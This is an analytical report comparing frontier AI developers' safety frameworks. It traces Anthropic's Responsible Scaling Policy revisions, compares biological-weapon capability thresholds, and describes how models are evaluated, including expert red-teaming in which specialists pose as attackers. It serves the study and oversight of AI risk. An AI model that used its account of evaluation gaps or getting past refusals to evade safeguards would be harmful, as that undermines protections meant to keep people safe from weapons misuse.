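|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 (amended three times by May 2026) | A model can significantly help people make chemical or biological weapons | Keep safeguards at least as strong as those of 2025; delay development only in certain situations involving competitors | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | No penalty; the board hears of serious breaches |
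| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | A model reaches the High or Critical level | High: adequate safeguards before deployment. Critical: adequate safeguards during development too | Chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal safety group | No penalty |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | A model reaches a "critical capability level" | Reduce the risk adequately before deployment | An internal governance body | No penalty |
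| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2 | A model could substantially contribute to a catastrophic attack | High: deploy only after safeguards reduce the risk to moderate. Critical: the same condition for further development | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk | No penalty; staff can report breaches confidentially |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework | A model exceeds a numerical limit in tests | Halt deployment under some conditions; no conditions for halting development | Staff whom xAI designates as "risk owners" | No penalty |

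All five companies leave the decision to their own employees, and none sets itself a penalty. The required actions also depend on words such as "adequate" and "sufficient", which the same employees interpret.

Meta's rewrite made its framework perhaps looser in one respect and stricter in another. In the first version, Meta promised to "stop development" of a model that reached the critical threshold if it could not reduce the risk. The second version labels the same tier "Develop with Mitigations", but Meta still allows development to continue only after safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate, so the practical change is smaller than the label suggests. Meta also used to ask whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, and now mainly asks whether it would contribute substantially to one. More models should reach the threshold as a result, because a model can contribute substantially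 without being the only way to carry out the attack.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind and has revised it often, so its policy offers the longest record of how such promises change. In explaining its latest revision, Anthropic (2026) describes the original policy of September 2023 as a series of if-then commitments. The company would introduce stricter safeguards if a model passed a certain level of ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon.

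Anthropic grouped the safeguards into fixed AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, a name that echoes the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle pathogens. ASL-2 covered the models of the time. ASL-3 was for models that could seriously help people with modest resources and expertise to make chemical or biological weapons. The company defined these two levels in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it did not yet know what models that powerful would require.

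Anthropic hoped this design would make its own teams treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, and would encourage competitors to adopt similar policies. It also hoped that when a model reached a threshold, it could use the evidence to persuade governments and other developers to act. It already suspected that it could not provide the safeguards for the highest levels by itself.

Anthropic loosened parts of the policy well before 2026. In October 2024 it extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. It also removed a fixed safety margin between its current models and the next threshold, saying that nobody could yet measure such a margin reliably. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below.

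On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against model theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model under ASL-3. Anthropic argued that the biological danger at this level came from many people getting past the safeguards, and that a single theft was less likely to cause this. The argument is reasonable, but the timing raises the suspicion that the deadline influenced the decision.

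After all these changes, version 2.2 still contained Anthropic's central pledge not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic would treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show otherwise. If neither the required safeguards nor a temporary substitute was possible, it would withdraw the model or, if the problem was security, delete the weights.

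But a footnote already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the danger. If it did so, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

### Version 3.0

Anthropic based the whole policy on the reasoning in that footnote in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The company no longer promises to keep the risk from its models acceptable regardless of what its competitors do. It now lists its own plans beside more ambitious recommendations for the industry, which it says it cannot commit to following unilaterally. It also dropped its general pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards.

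At the CB-1 threshold, which covers known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's plans remain close to its recommendations. The company will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which include automated filters on dangerous content, exemptions for vetted users and continual searches for weaknesses.

The difference is larger for novel weapons, the threshold called CB-2. Anthropic recommends that any developer whose model reaches it make a strong case that the model would not make even well-resourced groups significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It thinks this would probably require security at about the fourth of five levels on RAND's scale. Its own plan is to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, and to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the most worrying threats. In 2025 it had expected a roughly comparable threshold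 to require ASL-4, a stricter standard that it had not defined. The commitment that replaced it is weaker, but outsiders can check whether Anthropic meets it.

Anthropic also took on new reporting duties. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals, which are most useful when they have target dates, and Anthropic grades its own progress. It calls the goals nonbinding but commits to try not to lower them merely because it cannot reach them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), in February 2026 the company set a goal of finding weaknesses in its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. The deadline was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic recorded the goal as complete on 6 October 2026. A nonbinding goal can evidently lead to useful work, although Anthropic itself set this one and judged whether it had been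 met.

Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it assesses the residual risk, explains whether the benefits justify it and discloses where its practice has departed from earlier reports. If a decision to proceed relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are dangerous anyway, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can approve the report only with the explicit approval of the board and of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that also advises on changes to the policy. Review by outside experts is required only in limited circumstances.

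### The appendix on competitors

A duty to delay survives in an appendix, which covers three situations:

- If Anthropic has built or is about to build a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk. The duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
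- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that case, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall standard and delay its own models until it does.
- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

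Anthropic is most likely to face a situation between the first two, in which several companies are close together and at least one has weak safeguards. The appendix does not require Anthropic to delay in that case. Anthropic also judges the evidence about its competitors, and concedes that it will often have too little information to be sure which situation applies.

The appendix is also limited for biology, because a model could cross CB-2 without triggering either duty to delay. Both duties depend on a model being "highly capable", and for now Anthropic's test for that is whether the model could speed up AI research enough to fit two years of progress into one.

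The first situation was nearly tested in November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes an amendment to Anthropic's share prospectus in which the company declares that it has met its threshold for AI research. Anthropic based the declaration on what it expects from future models and did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have reached the threshold. Even if a highly capable model is imminent, the duty to delay applies only if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Amodei describes the leading American companies as often only a few months apart.

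### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' reply

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger to society depends on the actions of all developers. If a careful company pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The careful company also loses its influence on policy and its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

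The company's second reason is that thresholds proved harder to apply than it had expected, and biology is its main example. Its models now pass most quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but it cannot show that the risk is high either. A long laboratory trial it supported did not settle the question. Such inconclusive evidence did little to persuade governments or competitors to act.

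Anthropic also cites a political climate hostile to regulation, and requirements that no company can meet alone. RAND considers its own highest security level, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to satisfy, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

Of these reasons, only the argument about competitors directly supports dropping the pledge to pause, and its strength depends on how much one company's pause would reduce the danger while others carried on. Ambiguous test results make it hard to tell whether a model has triggered the pause, but version 2.2 already dealt with this by treating an uncertain case as though the model had crossed the threshold. Security standards that are impossible to meet are a reason to change those standards.

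*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, recounts criticism of Anthropic from Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode. Calvin objects that the company abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. He also objects to its huge spending on computing and its efforts to speed up AI research, since in his view a company that fears an AI race should be less willing to take part in one.

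Amodei replied by listing sacrifices Anthropic had made, including its support for California's safety law, very aggressive filtering of biological content and a delay to its Mythos model. Mowshowitz agrees that these were substantial. The filtering is good evidence that Anthropic takes biological risk seriously, since it turns away some paying customers with legitimate questions. But Anthropic chose to do all of these things, and Calvin's objection is about what the company must do when it would prefer not to.

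Anthropic did slow down later in the year. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company would begin training its next frontier model in January 2027 instead of November (Mathur, 2026, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). He wanted better security and alignment first, and said that no incident had prompted the delay. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

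These decisions suggest that Anthropic can still act with restraint after dropping the pledge. In April it had amended the policy to clarify that it could still pause whenever it saw fit. But a delay of this kind is not a commitment, because Anthropic had published no trigger for it, set the standard itself and would break no promise by resuming early. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* (2026) quotes Amodei as still calling a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

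### Does a promise bind if its maker can rewrite it?

A company can change its safety framework without anyone else's consent, unlike a party to an ordinary contract, so it can keep its promise, break it or rewrite it. Suppose, with invented figures, that openly breaking a promise would cost a company $500 million in lost trust, while rewriting it beforehand would cost $100 million. The company would do best to keep the promise if keeping it cost $50 million, but to rewrite it if keeping it cost $200 million.

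A company will therefore keep such a promise only as long as keeping it is less burdensome than amending it. In the example, a harsher penalty for breaking the promise would change nothing, because the company would amend the promise instead of breaking it.

Anthropic's record is consistent with this. The company activated ASL-3 in May 2025 without proof that its model had crossed the threshold. It says the policy pushed it to develop better filters for biological content, and it describes the cost as reasonable. The requirements it expected at higher levels might have been far more expensive, and it rewrote the policy before reaching them. One company's history cannot prove the rule, and Anthropic might have built the filters without any policy.

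The consequences of amending a pledge depend partly on reputation. Critics noticed that Anthropic had dropped the pledge, but this does not seem to have frightened investors. Nine months later, the company raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to KTVU. Investors may even have preferred a company that was less likely to stop selling its best models. Customers and governments might react differently, though none had an obvious way to make Anthropic restore the pledge.

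Staff may matter more in holding a frontier developer to its promises, because it depends on a small number of people whom competitors would gladly hire. Some of Anthropic's staff probably joined because of its promises. The company gives most staff its unredacted Risk Reports, lets them report suspected breaches anonymously and promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them raising safety concerns in public. These measures make it risky for the company to break a promise secretly. They offer less protection if it openly amends the promise, because that isn't a breach.

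Public records of changes make it harder to weaken a promise unnoticed. Anthropic (2026) lists every version of its policy on its website, with marked-up comparisons for most of the recent ones. In April 2026 the company clarified two passages of version 3.0 that outside readers had questioned. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August also has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report, including the revised CB-2 threshold.

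According to the same website, Anthropic reported four lapses of its own in 2024, including a round of tests that finished three days late, and judged that all four posed minimal risk. But in the same update, it lengthened the interval between tests and relaxed the rule on safety margins that it had not fully met. Disclosure let outsiders see the lapses and the rule changes, but it did not make the rules harder to loosen.

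Anthropic can easily amend its Responsible Scaling Policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether a model meets the policy, also propose changes to it. The board approves the changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no stated veto over them. Anthropic published eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026, four of them in the last three months of that period. Under version 2.2, it had to publish a new text before any change took effect, but under version 3.0 it may publish the text on the same day.

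Companies need some freedom to amend their commitments. Anthropic's first policy contained a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help, and the company later concluded that the level it had chosen did not justify ASL-3 safeguards. If nobody could have changed the policy, that mistake would have stayed in force. Companies would also promise much less if they expected to be held to their first draft forever.

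A company could keep this flexibility and still make convenient amendments harder. It could give 90 days' notice of any change that weakens a safeguard, require the consent of a body with no financial interest in the release, or apply the old rules to every model already in training. Anthropic took a small step in this direction in April 2026, when it allowed the Trust to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. The Trust still cannot block a change to the policy.

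California requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, so breaking a promise in one can now have legal consequences. But Anthropic addresses such laws partly through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. Calvin criticises it as weaker than the company's Responsible Scaling Policy and says it has no binding provisions on the use of models inside the company. If the legal duty covers only that document, Anthropic could legally break the stricter promises in the Responsible Scaling Policy.

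## Where the companies draw the line in biology

Each company chooses the thresholds that trigger its promises, so a company that sets them high enough can keep every promise and still do very little. Biological thresholds differ mainly in who gets help from the model, what the company compares that help with, what kind of threat is involved, how much harm it could do, and what the company must do once a model reaches the threshold.

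The table paraphrases the thresholds of four frontier developers. Anthropic's come from its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The others come from the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), which records the wording in force in May 2025. Google DeepMind and Meta have since revised their frameworks, so their rows combine the older threshold descriptions with the consequences in the later versions.

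| Threshold | Who gets the help | Compared with | Threat | Severity | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Not stated | Known chemical or biological weapons | Serious potential for catastrophe | Safeguards at least as strong as those of 2025 |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 | New chemical or biological weapons, from design to release | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | The same protections for a wider range of uses, and advice to policymakers |
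| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 | Known chemical or biological threats | Not stated | Adequate safeguards before deployment |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model can do the work itself | Not stated | A highly dangerous new threat, or a new or regulated one made without human intervention | For a new threat, comparable to the agents US health officials rank as most dangerous | Adequate safeguards during development too |
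| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | Someone with few resources | Not stated | Known or new | A mass casualty event | Adequate reduction of the risk before deployment |
| Meta, High and Critical | Small groups with low or moderate skill | Other research and tools available to the public | Chemical and biological | A catastrophic attack | High: no deployment until safeguards reduce the risk to moderate. Critical: the same condition for further development |

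xAI's limit is of a different type. In its framework of August 2025, the company aimed for its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biological and chemical weapons. This measures how reliably a model refuses, whereas the thresholds in the table measure what it could do for someone if it didn't. A very capable model that nearly always refuses would pass xAI's test, and a weak model that answers everything would fail. The test also gives little warning of what would happen if someone stole the model or got past its refusals.

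### Why the lower thresholds agree

The Frontier Model Forum found that by May 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had adopted much the same lower threshold. Roughly, a model reaches this threshold if it significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources they have.

The companies agree on this threshold partly because expertise is the most obvious thing that novices lack and that language models can offer. Far more people also have a basic scientific education than specialist training, so helping novices could increase the number of possible attackers the most. The threshold is also fairly easy to study in trials with novices, because the threats are already known and biologists can say roughly which skills matter.

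The companies also discussed the question with each other and with outside biosafety specialists through the Forum, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the line is in the right place than six independent judgements would have been.

The companies define a novice differently, so their agreement is looser than it looks. OpenAI's novice has a basic relevant technical background, which would exclude most of the public. Under Microsoft's framework, which the Forum also records, a model reaches the High level if it gives meaningful help with a known threat to someone with, for example, a scientific education. It reaches the Critical level if it significantly lowers the barriers for someone with little skill. Ranking the second case higher makes sense, because more people could misuse a model that can guide an unskilled person. Microsoft's Critical level therefore includes a case that OpenAI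 would probably place at High.

The Forum recommends using the shared threshold mainly to decide when to investigate further or add safeguards, because information alone may not be enough for an attack.

### Why the upper thresholds differ

The Forum reports full consensus only on help for people with little skill. Above that level, the companies' concerns differ. Anthropic asks whether a model can replace a rare specialist. OpenAI asks whether it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or whether it can complete the work without people. The Forum lists only one biological threshold each for Amazon and Google DeepMind.

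Because of these differences, a model can reach one company's threshold but not the other's. For example, an AI system that could make a known, regulated pathogen by controlling laboratory equipment without human involvement would reach OpenAI's Critical level, which explicitly includes this case. It would not reach Anthropic's CB-2, because the pathogen is not new. OpenAI would then need adequate safeguards before continuing development, while Anthropic's plan for CB-2 would not yet apply.

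Companies have less evidence to help them agree at this level. They can recruit hundreds of novices for studies, but Anthropic estimates that there are only "hundreds" of the specialists it has in mind worldwide. Nobody can safely test whether a team could build a new weapon, and no past attack shows which missing skill would have been decisive. Each company therefore has to imagine how such an attack might happen, and it bases its threshold on the scenario it finds most plausible.

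Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, criticise companies for setting thresholds ad hoc and with little justification. They also point out that companies often rely on private tests, so outsiders can't easily check whether a model has crossed a threshold. They tried to derive a minimum that would apply to every company, but found too little evidence to support a number for biology.

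They describe a further obstacle in their analysis of cyber attacks, where OpenAI's threshold depends on what a model can do and Google DeepMind's depends on how much additional harm would result, so a model could cross one and not the other. The same problem arises in biology. Google DeepMind's 2025 wording requires a substantial increase in someone's ability to cause mass casualties. A model that taught a novice to make a known but not very deadly agent might reach OpenAI's High level without meeting that condition.

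### How much help is significant

Every company in the Forum's list qualifies the help with a word such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material". The Forum concedes that developers must judge for themselves what these words mean, and suggests that they agree on a definition. On any plausible reading, the words exclude at least trivial help, such as repeating a textbook paragraph or finding in a minute what a search engine would find in two.

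Harder cases depend on the exact wording of each threshold. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of making a weapon from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. Amazon's threshold requires that a non-expert be able to "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon, and a 3 in 10,000 chance is not reliable. OpenAI's High level requires that the help enable novices to create a threat, and it is doubtful that this increase would do so. Anthropic's CB-1 requires only that the model significantly help them, and a threefold increase might qualify. The same model could therefore cross one company's lower threshold and fall well short of another's, even though the Forum treats them as variations on a single idea.

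Anthropic's 2025 novice threshold covered help with "obtaining, producing, or deploying" a weapon, while its replacement, CB-1, covers help to "create/obtain and deploy" one. On a strict reading, a model that helped someone make a weapon but not use it would have crossed the old threshold but would not cross the new one. Anthropic probably does not read the wording so strictly, since it already treats several of its models as having CB-1 capabilities, but an outside auditor would have to ask the company which reading it uses.

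The 2025 version also described the test in more detail. Anthropic compared what people could achieve with full access to the model to what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023, assuming that they had funding, up to a year to work and no specialised expertise at the start. The wording of CB-1 includes none of these conditions. The change matters little for models that Anthropic already treats as past the line, but it gives other developers less detail to follow if they want to apply the same standard.

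### Compared with what

OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so everything that public chatbots have added since then is counted as the new model's effect.

Suppose that 5 of 100 novices could complete a task with the tools of 2021, 15 could with today's internet, including older AI models that anyone can use, and 18 could with a new model. With the new model, 13 more people succeed than with the 2021 tools, or 3.6 times as many, but three more than with today's tools, or 1.2 times as many. OpenAI, which uses the 2021 baseline, could reasonably call the help meaningful, while a company that compared its model with current public tools, as Amazon and Meta did in 2025, could reasonably say that the model added little.

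The Forum explains the case for a fixed year. If the baseline moves, each new model may look only slightly better than what people already have, so a company might never find significant uplift even as the total help available to an attacker grows greatly. In the example, a rise from 5 successes to 18 in small steps would never cross the threshold. But the Forum also thinks a fixed year may become too inflexible as the wider risk changes. Eventually almost any competent model will do better than the tools of 2021, and the threshold will no longer help a company tell a dangerous release from an ordinary one.

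A fixed baseline is also awkward to test. To limit a control group to what was available in 2021, researchers have to block chatbots and AI-written search summaries, and ideally any scientific papers and tutorials published since then. If they miss some of these, the control group does too well and the model's contribution looks smaller than it is. Using today's internet is easier, but then a trial in January may give a different result from an identical trial in December.

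Anthropic has moved its 2023 baseline from one threshold to the other. Its 2025 novice threshold used the online resources of 2023 as its baseline, but CB-1 does not specify a year. CB-2 had no stated baseline until May 2026, when Anthropic defined the baseline as a world in which the best AI models are those of 2023. This addition is sensible because each new Claude model might otherwise be compared with the one before it and never seem to replace a specialist.

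### Whether an expert's time counts

Someone who already knows how to make a biological weapon might use a model only to work faster. OpenAI's High level does not cover this, because it concerns novices. Its Critical level covers experts only if the model enables them to develop a highly dangerous new threat, which arguably excludes experts who would have succeeded without it. Microsoft counts helping experts with known threats, but only at its Medium level.

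Speed can still matter a good deal. For example, a team that needed three years to finish a weapon and had a 30% chance of being discovered each year would finish undetected about 34% of the time. If a model cut the work to one year, that figure would rise to 70%. The team's chance of success would roughly double even if it learned nothing it could not have worked out for itself.

Anthropic has changed its upper threshold. The version it added in March 2025, then called CBRN-4, covered models that could help moderately resourced states with their weapons programmes, including by "substantially accelerating existing processes". The current wording of CB-2 leaves out acceleration and is based on whether the model can take the place of a scarce expert.

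In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic says the model may save even experts substantial time on known weapons. For new weapons, it expects only limited uplift for people who could not otherwise develop them, but it is uncertain how much the model could speed up those who could. Anthropic repeats that uncertainty in its card for Claude Sonnet 5. If a later model greatly sped up expert teams without replacing anyone, CB-2 would not clearly apply.

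### How Anthropic revised CB-2

The wording of CB-2 changed on 26 May 2026. Before that, under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), a model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help threat actors create or obtain, and then deploy, weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic gave moderately resourced teams with expert support as an example of such actors.

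Read literally, this wording is broad. A team of that kind already has experts, so a model could significantly help it by reviewing the literature well or correcting mistakes, and many recent models can do both. The difficult condition is the severity of the weapon. If one accepts that such a team might build something far worse than COVID-19, the distinction between a dangerous model and a merely useful one depends mostly on what counts as helping "significantly".

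Anthropic published its system cards for Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 under this wording. It judged that Mythos Preview fell short of the threshold because of weaknesses in open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgement and deciding which hypotheses to pursue.

Version 3.3 of the policy then introduced the current test. To meet it, a model must be able to substitute for the rare expertise that is now the main barrier to developing new weapons. A well-resourced team using the model must be able to carry out the whole process, from designing an agent to spreading it, without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise have needed. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, kept this wording.

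The revision makes the threshold harder to reach in some ways and easier in others, as three invented models show.

| What the model can do | Wording until May 2026 | Wording since then |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the time an expert team needs to make a weapon far worse than COVID-19 | Probably crossed | Not crossed, if the team could have finished without a rare specialist |
| Replace a rare specialist throughout the development of a new weapon about as harmful as COVID-19 | Not crossed | Crossed |
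| Replace a rare specialist in designing a weapon far worse than COVID-19, but not in the later stages | Arguably crossed | Not crossed |

Anthropic has applied the new wording several times. Its card for Opus 4.8 says the model does not cross CB-2, mainly because it is less capable than Mythos Preview, so the company ran only automated tests and no trials with people.

On 9 June, two weeks after the rewording, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic also thought that the model could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors if it had no safeguards.

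In July Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. In September it said the same of Mythos 5.1, though "with some uncertainty". An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2. But the reviewers think this level of testing will probably be too shallow for more powerful models, and they want Anthropic to develop new tests with third parties and run more trials with people. Later that month, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 did not reach CB-2 either.

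### Clarification or a new line

In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic calls the new wording a clarification of what it had always intended. It believes its earlier arguments that models had not crossed the old threshold would also hold for the new one. On its policy website, Anthropic uses the stronger word "revises" and says the change matches the threshold more closely to the danger it is concerned about.

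The decision on Mythos Preview supports Anthropic's account. The weaknesses the company cited in April would stop a model from replacing a leading scientist, which suggests that Anthropic was already applying something like the later test. Anthropic also lowered the required severity from far beyond COVID-19 to comparable with it, which it would have had no reason to do if it only wanted to avoid crossing its own line. The new text is also more precise. It describes the team, fixes a baseline year and gives a rough number of specialists, so critics have more to hold the company to.

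However, Anthropic's argument covers only the models it had already judged. A new wording could produce the same result for all those models and a different one for the next, and Mythos 5 may be an example. The finding that it could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors is very close to the old test of whether a model could significantly help threat actors. The old test also required damage far beyond COVID-19, so the finding does not prove that Mythos 5 would have met it, but Anthropic would have found it much harder to explain why the model did not.

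The timing also invites suspicion, because Anthropic changed the wording two weeks before publishing its assessment of Mythos 5 and may well have had early results by then. This does not show bad faith, since testing a stronger model can also reveal that the wording was too vague. Anthropic could remove much of the doubt by publishing an assessment of Mythos 5 under both wordings and the date it first drafted the new one.

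Anthropic appears to have moved the line, probably towards where it had meant the line to be. "Clarification" accurately describes the intention but understates the effect, since a model could cross one version of the line and not the other.

The change may have made little practical difference to Mythos 5, because Anthropic introduced protections against new weapons as well as known ones even though it judged that CB-2 had not been crossed. It then released Claude Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. But declaring CB-2 crossed would have committed Anthropic to those protections, which it now provides by choice. It would also have drawn attention to the gap between Anthropic's own plans and what it recommends for the whole industry at that level.

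### Warning levels below the line

The current wording of CB-2 also makes it easier to argue that a model has not crossed the threshold than that it has. An assessor needs evidence about the entire process to show that the model has crossed it, but can argue the opposite by finding one stage where the model falls short or the evidence is missing. If an assessor is 80% confident that a model could replace a specialist at each of four stages, and the stages are independent, they can be only 41% confident that it could do so at all four. Ethical limits make the imbalance worse because they prevent companies from testing the whole process.

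One proposed remedy is to keep CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and add warning levels between them. Each level would concern a particular bottleneck, such as planning or the amount of expert correction a team needs, and the company would commit in advance to a safeguard for when a model reaches that level. For example, a company might promise to restrict some biological help to vetted users if a trial showed that the model halved a skilled team's planning time. Companies would then have to act on partial evidence or explain why they had not.

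The proposal would be particularly useful for expert acceleration, which Anthropic measures and worries about but CB-2 doesn't clearly cover. It would also commit companies to precautions they now take at their own discretion, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.

Choosing the levels would be difficult, though. Anthropic already defines scores on its automated tests that it considers notable, and Opus 4.8 exceeds several of them. If a company based its warning levels on tests like these, the newest models would cross most of the levels at once. Trials with people are more informative but slow and expensive, and a company that releases a model every few weeks could not run one for each release. An attacker might also learn from detailed public levels which obstacles a model removes, so a company might have to give the exact criteria only to an auditor. A company could also rewrite a warning level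 as easily as it can rewrite CB-2.

A simpler precaution would be to restore the burden of proof from version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which treated uncertain cases as having crossed the threshold. If Anthropic applied that rule to CB-2, "a much less clear judgment" might be enough to trigger the safeguards, and the company would not need to define new levels. But the rule would treat a model that narrowly fails to replace a specialist the same as one that easily can.

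The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, published its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* with the safety organisation Concordia AI in July 2025. From the start, the framework has had a yellow line, which serves as an early warning, and a red line, which marks a risk the laboratory considers intolerable. Below the yellow line, a developer can release a model as usual and keep monitoring it. Between the lines, the developer should strengthen its safeguards and control who can use the model. Beyond the red line, it should suspend development, deployment or both. The laboratory considers where a model would be used and who might misuse it, as well as what the model can do.

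When the laboratory first tested recent models against these lines, it found that none had crossed a red line. For biological and chemical risks, it could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line. A company with a single high threshold could have reported, on the same evidence, that its model had not crossed it. The yellow line let the laboratory recommend more caution without first proving that anyone could build a weapon.

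But a warning that applies to most recent models does not help anyone decide which of them needs the most protection. The yellow zone also extends from the first signs of danger to a risk that nobody should accept, so "stronger safeguards" could mean almost anything within it. A company that adopted the design would probably need several yellow lines, each with its own required safeguard. These would be much the same as the intermediate levels that critics want Anthropic to add.

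## How companies test whether a model has crossed the line

A threshold has no effect until someone decides that a model has reached it. Companies cannot test this directly, because they would have to let people try to build a weapon, so they test something safer and infer the rest. They use four kinds of test, ordered here from the furthest removed from real harm to the closest: written questions, long conversations between specialists and the model, trials in which people plan or solve problems on a computer, and laboratory trials with harmless materials. The tests become more expensive in the same order, from a few hours of computing to months of work with paid volunteers.

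Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 distinguishes tests that can rule a model out from tests that can rule it in. Ruling a model out means showing with enough evidence that it is below a threshold. An easy test can do this, because a model that fails questions a competent biologist finds routine is very unlikely to be able to do a biologist's work. Ruling a model in means showing that it has crossed the threshold, which takes consistent success at realistic tasks and usually a trial with people. Most of Anthropic's tests at that time were rule-out tests.

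### Question benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that a computer can mark. It is cheap to run and lets anyone compare models. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, estimated that benchmarks made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

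They consider SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) the most informative of the common tests. Each question describes a laboratory problem, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. SecureBio chose problems whose answers are useful in practice and hard to find online, but left out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a version with 279 questions, 172 of which need images, and gives results only for the 107 that don't.

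In the strictest form of the test, each question lists several statements, and the person or model must select all the true ones and no false ones. A blind guess would succeed about once in 16 tries with four statements, and about once in 1,000 with ten. Expert virologists averaged only 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, with internet access, partly because of this strict marking, so the score does not mean that they are wrong about most of their daily work.

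Anthropic set its cut-off for VCT at the experts' average. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already passed that score when Anthropic assessed Opus 4, so Anthropic called the test saturated. A month later, Ho and Berg described VCT as one of the few biological benchmarks that models had not saturated, because their scores were still far from 100%. TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a tracker of test results, puts the later Claude Opus 4.5 at 48%. The two descriptions are compatible, because companies can still use VCT to compare how much virology models know, but can no longer use it to rule out that a leading model has crossed the line.

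Ho and Berg have less confidence in two other common benchmarks. In one section of LAB-Bench, the model must spot errors that the designers inserted into published procedures, but a real attacker could read the correct version. The questions in WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, remind them of a science quiz.

A low benchmark score is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but a high score doesn't necessarily mean that the model would be of practical help.

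### Expert red-teaming

In expert red-teaming, specialists act as attackers and question the model at length. Biosecurity staff at the consultancy Deloitte tested Opus 4 this way for three days, with and without its safeguards. Their written report, which gave no score, described substantially more risk in certain parts of the process of acquiring a weapon, but also critical errors that would have stopped many attackers.

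Anthropic's upper threshold concerned help for experts. To test Opus 4 against it, the company relied on one bioengineering specialist, who questioned the model for two days. In a similar exercise with Claude Opus 4.5, according to Anthropic, the expert judged some of the model's ideas for enhanced biological threats to be credible, which no earlier model had achieved. Anthropic called this a preliminary early warning sign and planned more tests. The US government's testing centre also questioned the model, within one week.

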